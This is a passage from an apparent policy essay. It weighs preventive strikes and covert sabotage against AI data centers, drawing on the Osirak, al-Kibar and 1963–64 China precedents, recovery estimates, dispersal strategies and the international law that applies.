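Better methods work more slowly. If they keep making computation about three times as effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the remaining chips could do what the full set did before the strike after this many years:

ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 3

| Share of computing power lost | Recovery with new chips alone | Recovery with better methods alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | About 2½ months | About 4 months |
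| 50 percent | About 4 months | About 7½ months |
| 90 percent | About 6½ months | About 25 months |

On the same assumptions about new chips, the developer's computing power would still be about one month behind its original plan a year after a 30 percent loss, and a little over three months behind a year after a 90 percent loss.

These figures describe a favorable case for the developer, with a single attack, investors who keep paying, and enough new buildings with power for the chips. Developers also need computing power to find better methods, so a heavy loss would slow that kind of recovery too. A rival can adopt many of the same methods, and those it adopts would help the struck developer regain its old level but not catch up with the rival.

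How soon a bombed data center could be replaced depends mostly on chip supply. Yandex can't count on new Nvidia chips, so the middle column of the table does not apply to it. China can fall back on Huawei's less efficient chips, but American export controls limit what its companies can buy abroad. An American developer could order more chips but might have to wait. Tom's Hardware lists the chip shortage among the obstacles to Amazon's repairs in the Gulf.

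TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, is the nearest equivalent to France, which supplied the Osirak reactor. A developer that lost a data center could rebuild if TSMC kept delivering, but each destroyed chip would be much harder to replace if export controls had already cut the developer off. Export controls therefore make the damage from a strike last longer, but they also slow a rival without any bombing.

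### Dispersal, copied models and hidden sites

A developer that spreads its chips over many sites reduces the share it can lose in one strike. With ten equal sites, losing one would lengthen a 100-day training run to about 111 days. But distant chips take longer to exchange results, so the run would be slower from the start unless the developer found methods that need less communication. The developer would also have to find power and guards for every site.

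The Gulf attacks have led the UAE to revise its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). EnterpriseAM describes a possible network of data centers across the country, but the government has not decided on it. Officials have also hinted at building underground, which would cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

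In 2022 Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems to other countries. Russia kept its own at home, partly because of sanctions and partly because its policy is to keep data under national control. *Data centre warfare* (2026), from DIESL, a research group led by Aalto and Oxford professor Vili Lehdonvirta, concludes that Russia is now more exposed than Ukraine to attacks on its data centers. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian branch estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in or near Moscow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. A government might hesitate to store its most powerful AI model abroad, however, because the host country could copy the weights.

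A developer that lost its own model's weights could start from someone else's. Some companies publish weights that anyone can download and train further, and stolen weights would also work. Either would save the developer much of the cost of training from scratch, but it would still need chips to run the model for many users or to train a successor.

Small hidden sites would be harder to find and bomb, but replacing the largest American site, at about 1,037 MW, would take more than 100 of them at 10 MW each. Each would need its own power supply and a delivery of chips, and either could attract attention. This makes hidden sites more useful for continuing small-scale research than for repeating the largest training runs.

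### Would an attacked country respond as Iraq did?

After the Osirak strike, Iraq switched to another technical route, put more effort into its nuclear program and hid it better. Each of these responses could happen again with AI, but for different reasons.

Iraq turned to enrichment because it could not get another reactor. An AI developer that could still buy chips would have little reason to change its methods. One that couldn't, like Yandex, might rent machines abroad, build on another company's published model or focus on methods that need less computing power. None of these would require mastering an unfamiliar technology, as enrichment did for Iraqi scientists.

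Whether a country would put in more effort depends partly on who pays. Saddam could order more scientists onto the bomb program, but private companies and their investors pay for most large data centers. So far they have mostly kept building in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reports that work has continued there on more than $100 billion of major AI projects despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. The attacks may still have deterred some customers. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the UAE campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware. The war may not be the only reason.

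An attack on a country's own territory could prompt its government to give the leading AI developer most of the surviving chips, which could leave the project the strike was meant to stop with more chips than before. Suppose that developer has 30 percent of the country's AI chips and a strike destroys half of every company's stock. If the government then gave the developer 80 percent of what was left, it would have 40 percent of the original total, a third more than before the attack. Many of those chips would be in the wrong place or of the wrong type, and their previous users would suffer, but a government whose country had just been bombed might accept those drawbacks.

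Reduced visibility is the most likely of the three. Yandex announced the transfer of its supercomputers to safer locations less than three weeks after the first strike. Ukraine has started moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, according to Tom's Hardware. After an attack, a government could also restrict the announcements, permits and press reports that outsiders rely on, though the heat and power use of the largest sites would be harder to hide.

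Iraq needed about six years after Osirak to begin building enrichment plants on a large scale. A developer that still had its weights, code and researchers could resume work as soon as it had enough chips and power, possibly within months. The attacker would then have to find the new sites with less public information than it had about the old ones.

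## Could an attack on a nuclear-armed rival stay secret and unanswered?

A bombing raid on a large data center in China or the United States would almost certainly become public, and the victim would probably retaliate. Iraq and Syria did not strike back after Israel bombed their reactors, but neither had nuclear weapons, Iraq was already fighting Iran, and Syria could pretend it had lost nothing. A closer precedent is from 1963 and 1964, when American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear program and asked the Soviet Union for help, but eventually let China test its bomb. Covert sabotage of an AI project is more likely than a bombing raid to go unanswered, but it would probably do less damage.

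### Why Iraq and Syria held back

Israel admitted the Osirak raid within a day, so secrecy does not explain why Iraq did not retaliate. In June 1981 Iraq had been at war with Iran for more than eight months, had no border with Israel, and had few weapons that could reach it. In 1991, when it had longer-range missiles, Iraq fired about 40 of them at Israel, mainly to split the coalition that was driving it out of Kuwait.

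In 2007, Syria had chemical weapons and missiles that could reach Israeli cities. But it would probably have lost a war, and Assad avoided pressure to start one by denying that Israel had hit anything important.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | China and the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | None | Hundreds in China, thousands in the United States |
| Other wars | Fighting Iran | None | The United States in conflict with Iran, China at peace |
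| Conventional means of retaliation | Few | Missiles, but weaker forces than Israel's | Extensive on both sides |
| Reason to hide the loss | None | Syria had built the reactor in breach of its IAEA agreement | Little, since no treaty bans AI data centers |

An attack on a nuclear-armed state doesn't always lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centers in October 2026, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, and each was already bombing the other's data centers. A peacetime strike on the Chinese or American mainland would not be part of an existing exchange of attacks, and neither government could be sure how the other would interpret it.

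The victim would also have many conventional ways to respond. China could attack American bases in Asia, satellites, computer networks or data centers. The United States probably has more large AI sites than China, so it would have more to lose if the two countries attacked each other's data centers. The American conflict with Iran occupies some US forces, as Iraq's war with Iran occupied Iraqi forces in 1981, but it leaves the US nuclear arsenal free.

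### What Washington considered in 1963 and 1964

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the American debate about China's nuclear program from declassified documents. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the program.

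That April, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by forces from Taiwan, conventional air attacks and a nuclear strike on a selected target. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

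Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow, which was quarreling with Beijing. In July 1963 he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

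Some officials hoped to disguise an attack. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese sites. At a White House meeting in June 1963, Foster suggested that Washington could deal with China if Moscow cooperated, if necessary through "an accidental drop" on its nuclear sites, according to Gizmodo. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that the State Department's published history left that phrase out. The sites were so deep inside China that a bomber was very unlikely to have reached them by mistake.

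In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid using American transport. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation like the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he said had rested more on hope than on realistic appraisals.

### Why the United States held back

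Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against an attack. In October 1963 he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance in Asia. American forces could devastate China, which could not yet strike the United States, so China would probably keep its weapons to deter an attack.

In April 1964 Johnson examined the possible attacks. A conventional air raid would need a great many sorties, and the United States might not know where all the important sites were. A successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson thought a covert operation was the most politically feasible option, but only if the United States could dissociate itself from the operation. He doubted that the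 United States could convincingly hide its help if Taiwan carried out an air raid.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They left open the options of attacking China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason and acting jointly with Moscow. The joint options included warning China not to test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower.

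Johnson was also seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace, which gave him another reason to wait. Burr and Richelson think nobody can say how much the election mattered. Begin also faced an approaching election in 1981, but it may have discouraged him from postponing his raid again.

### What an attack would have missed

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, but radioactive debris showed that it used enriched uranium.

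American officials had also misidentified one of the main targets. They believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor, but the plant there actually processed uranium. In autumn 1963 the United States tried to have an infrared camera flown over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running, because a running reactor would have ruled out bombing. Begin and Olmert later hurried to strike Osirak and al-Kibar before those reactors started running, for the same reason.

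American experts thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small to make bomb-grade uranium, but it had done so by mid-January 1964. Saboteurs sent only to Baotou would have left that plant intact. On 26 August, the CIA still expected no test before 1965, but China tested 51 days later.

China's nuclear test had milder consequences than Kennedy had feared. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not begin a campaign against its neighbors. Washington restricted trade that might help the Chinese program, and President Richard Nixon later sought better relations with Beijing. The worry that other Asian countries would follow was partly right. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but Japan never built one.

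In August 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. China already had nuclear weapons, so this threat is a closer parallel to the present than anything Kennedy considered. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it is still unclear whether it meant to.

Burr and Richelson conclude that an American attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". They wrote with hindsight, and China's caution doesn't prove that the next nuclear power will be cautious. Restraint also left China with a nuclear arsenal that any American president must now reckon with when considering whether to bomb a Chinese data center. But Robert Johnson's estimate of four or five years suggests that a raid in 1964 would only have delayed that arsenal.

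### Could anyone deny bombing a commercial data center?

Israel's silence about its 2007 strike worked partly because Syria had an undeclared reactor to hide. A country whose AI data center was bombed would have nothing comparable to hide and could show the world the damage.

Unlike al-Kibar, a data center has customers and insurers, so many private people would also learn of the attack. Customers notice within seconds when a service fails. Employees talk to their families, and a publicly traded company has to tell investors about a major loss. Insurers would investigate the cause, because property policies commonly exclude acts of war. The Intercept reported that Amazon publicly described the damage after Iranian drones hit its sites in March 2026.

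China could hide a loss more easily than the United States could. If the site were remote, run by the state and closed to outside customers, censors might suppress the news for a while or blame a fire. Companies can also dispute how much they have lost, as Yandex did after the strikes on its supercomputers. Hiding the damage would reduce public pressure to respond, but the country's leaders and generals would still know about it and might retaliate to discourage another attack.

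Secrecy could make escalation more likely. Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that Beijing or Moscow might mistake a limited raid deep inside China for the start of a major attack. To prevent such a mistake, an attacker would want to tell the victim quickly what it had hit and that no more strikes were coming, which it could not do while denying the raid.

### Covert sabotage

Sabotage that looks like an accident avoids some of these problems. Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sorts ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups: making attacks likely to fail, threatening to punish attackers, and offering rivals benefits for restraint. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

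Keeping sabotage deniable also limits what it can achieve. The damage has to look like something that could have gone wrong anyway, and repeated failures make the victim suspicious. The Stuxnet worm, for example, did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran did not go to war over it, but American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks, and some analysts regard those attacks as retaliation. An AI developer that keeps recent copies of its work might lose only days to a similar disruption.

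Deniable sabotage is also a poor deterrent. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose works only if developers expect sabotage. A developer that believes a failed training run was an accident has no reason to change its plans. If it discovers the sabotage, the attacker can no longer count on avoiding retaliation. Chips and software often fail during large training runs, so a government that expected sabotage might also punish a rival for an ordinary fault.

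### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have studied the question in most detail. Their working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, became a RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables that affect whether a state attacks:

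- how the balance of power is expected to shift, including its size and speed
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable

By these measures, Begin had strong reasons to attack Osirak. He expected an Iraqi bomb to threaten Israel's existence, the project depended on one reactor, Iraq could do little to retaliate, and he thought Saddam would use the weapon. An American or Chinese leader might expect AGI to shift power just as much. But an attack on data centers would probably achieve less, since developers can copy model weights, and the attacker could suffer far worse consequences.

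Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They don't give a number, and there are no past AGI races to check their judgement against. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

This finding fits the Israeli cases better than MAIM. Most experts believe that Israel already had the Middle East's only nuclear weapons in 1981, so both reactor strikes protected a monopoly. MAIM mainly relies on countries that are behind to sabotage the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more likely attacker is a leader trying to keep its sole lead. That is closer to the CNAS report's scenario of a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

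In their analysis, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. These beliefs could cause a war even if they were wrong. Leaders who think AI will spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would expect more time to catch up and have less reason to attack.

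Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about powerful AI or to say little and hope for the best. On the RAND analysis, convincing them that AGI will be decisive could make an attack more likely. Keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because they might then first learn of a breakthrough in a crisis, with no time to examine the evidence. The American debate of 1963–64 suggests a better approach. Robert Johnson worked out in detail for his superiors what a Chinese bomb would and would not change.

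### Riding out an attack

An attack is less attractive if it would achieve less. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AGI work over many well-protected sites with spare capacity, so that losing one or two would not stop it. Frelinger and Mueller build this idea into a wider strategy called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, a force can ride out an attack if it can survive and still respond. Such forces reduced the pressure on each superpower to strike first during the Cold War.

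Their strategy would strengthen the American AI industry against disruption and prepare the armed forces to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the race to AGI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible. They do not present the strategy as a plan for winning or slowing the race. A country that could cope with temporarily being second would have less reason to bomb whoever was ahead.

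MAIM needs AI projects to remain vulnerable so that threats against them are believable, while AGI Rideout tries to remove that vulnerability. But a rival may see a dispersed, protected AI industry as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance, so Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the powers. Unlike a threat, resilience can limit the damage from an attack even if deterrence fails.

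### The legal argument

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words strictly. Others accept anticipatory self-defense, or force against an attack that has not yet begun, but usually only when the attack is imminent and no peaceful means could stop it. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and an attack its owner might launch months later is far from imminent.

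Osirak is a weak precedent for a broader right of self-defense. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Defenders of the raid's legality reply that the Council imposed no sanctions. They add that the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, based her government's judgement on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means and did not reject anticipatory self-defense altogether. They can also point to the near silence of other governments after the 2007 strike on al-Kibar.

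That silence is weak evidence about the law. States can change international law through what they do and accept as lawful, but Israel did not admit the 2007 strike for more than ten years, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Israel's secrecy helped to prevent a war, but it also made the strike less useful as a precedent.

Different rules apply to what an army may attack once a war has begun. Lawyers interviewed by The Intercept explain that any building counts as civilian unless it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite advantage. A data center that runs military systems can meet this test, even if it also serves civilians. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, says that a data center training a model could also qualify if the model is being used in military operations at the time. Attacking a site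 that trains a general model an army might use one day would be much harder to justify.

An attacker also has to limit harm to civilians. In an article quoted by The Intercept, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that an attacker must, if it can, hit only the part of a data center that holds military servers. That could be very difficult, because even cloud companies do not always know what their customers are running on a particular machine.

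### Would high enough stakes override these restraints?

A government that expected to lose everything by waiting might attack despite the law and the risk of retaliation. If superintelligence would let a rival disarm or rule every other country, a nuclear arsenal might soon be worthless, and the last chance to use force would come before the system was finished. In a passage quoted by Clark, Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might then "roll the iron dice". But they would have to believe that the shift in power was decisive and permanent, that their enemies were committed to destroying them, and that an attack could prevent this without starting a general war.

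James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would make nuclear weapons worthless. A disarming first strike would have to work perfectly on the first try, without a realistic test, against an opponent that could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks. Delaney makes a similar point about superintelligence, at least in its early form. If they are right, a country that falls behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to gamble on attacking a rival's data centers. But Mueller's warning about perceptions still applies, because a frightened leader may not believe that the country's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion.

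A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the leader believes. Suppose that losing the race and fighting a nuclear war would be equally disastrous. An attack then reduces the total danger only if:

chance of disaster without an attack × share of that danger the attack removes > chance that the attack causes a nuclear war

If a leader sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and expects a strike to remove only a fifth of it because the rival would rebuild, the strike lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points (0.10 × 0.20). A strike with more than a 2 percent chance of causing nuclear war would then make matters worse. A leader who sees a 50 percent chance of disaster and expects the strike to remove half of it would accept up to a 25 percent risk of nuclear war.

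Higher stakes can also increase the risk of war, because the victim may share the attacker's beliefs about AI. A government convinced that superintelligence will decide its survival would see the destruction of its leading project as a threat to that survival. It would have a strong reason to retaliate against the attacker's own data centers before the attacker could build superintelligence.
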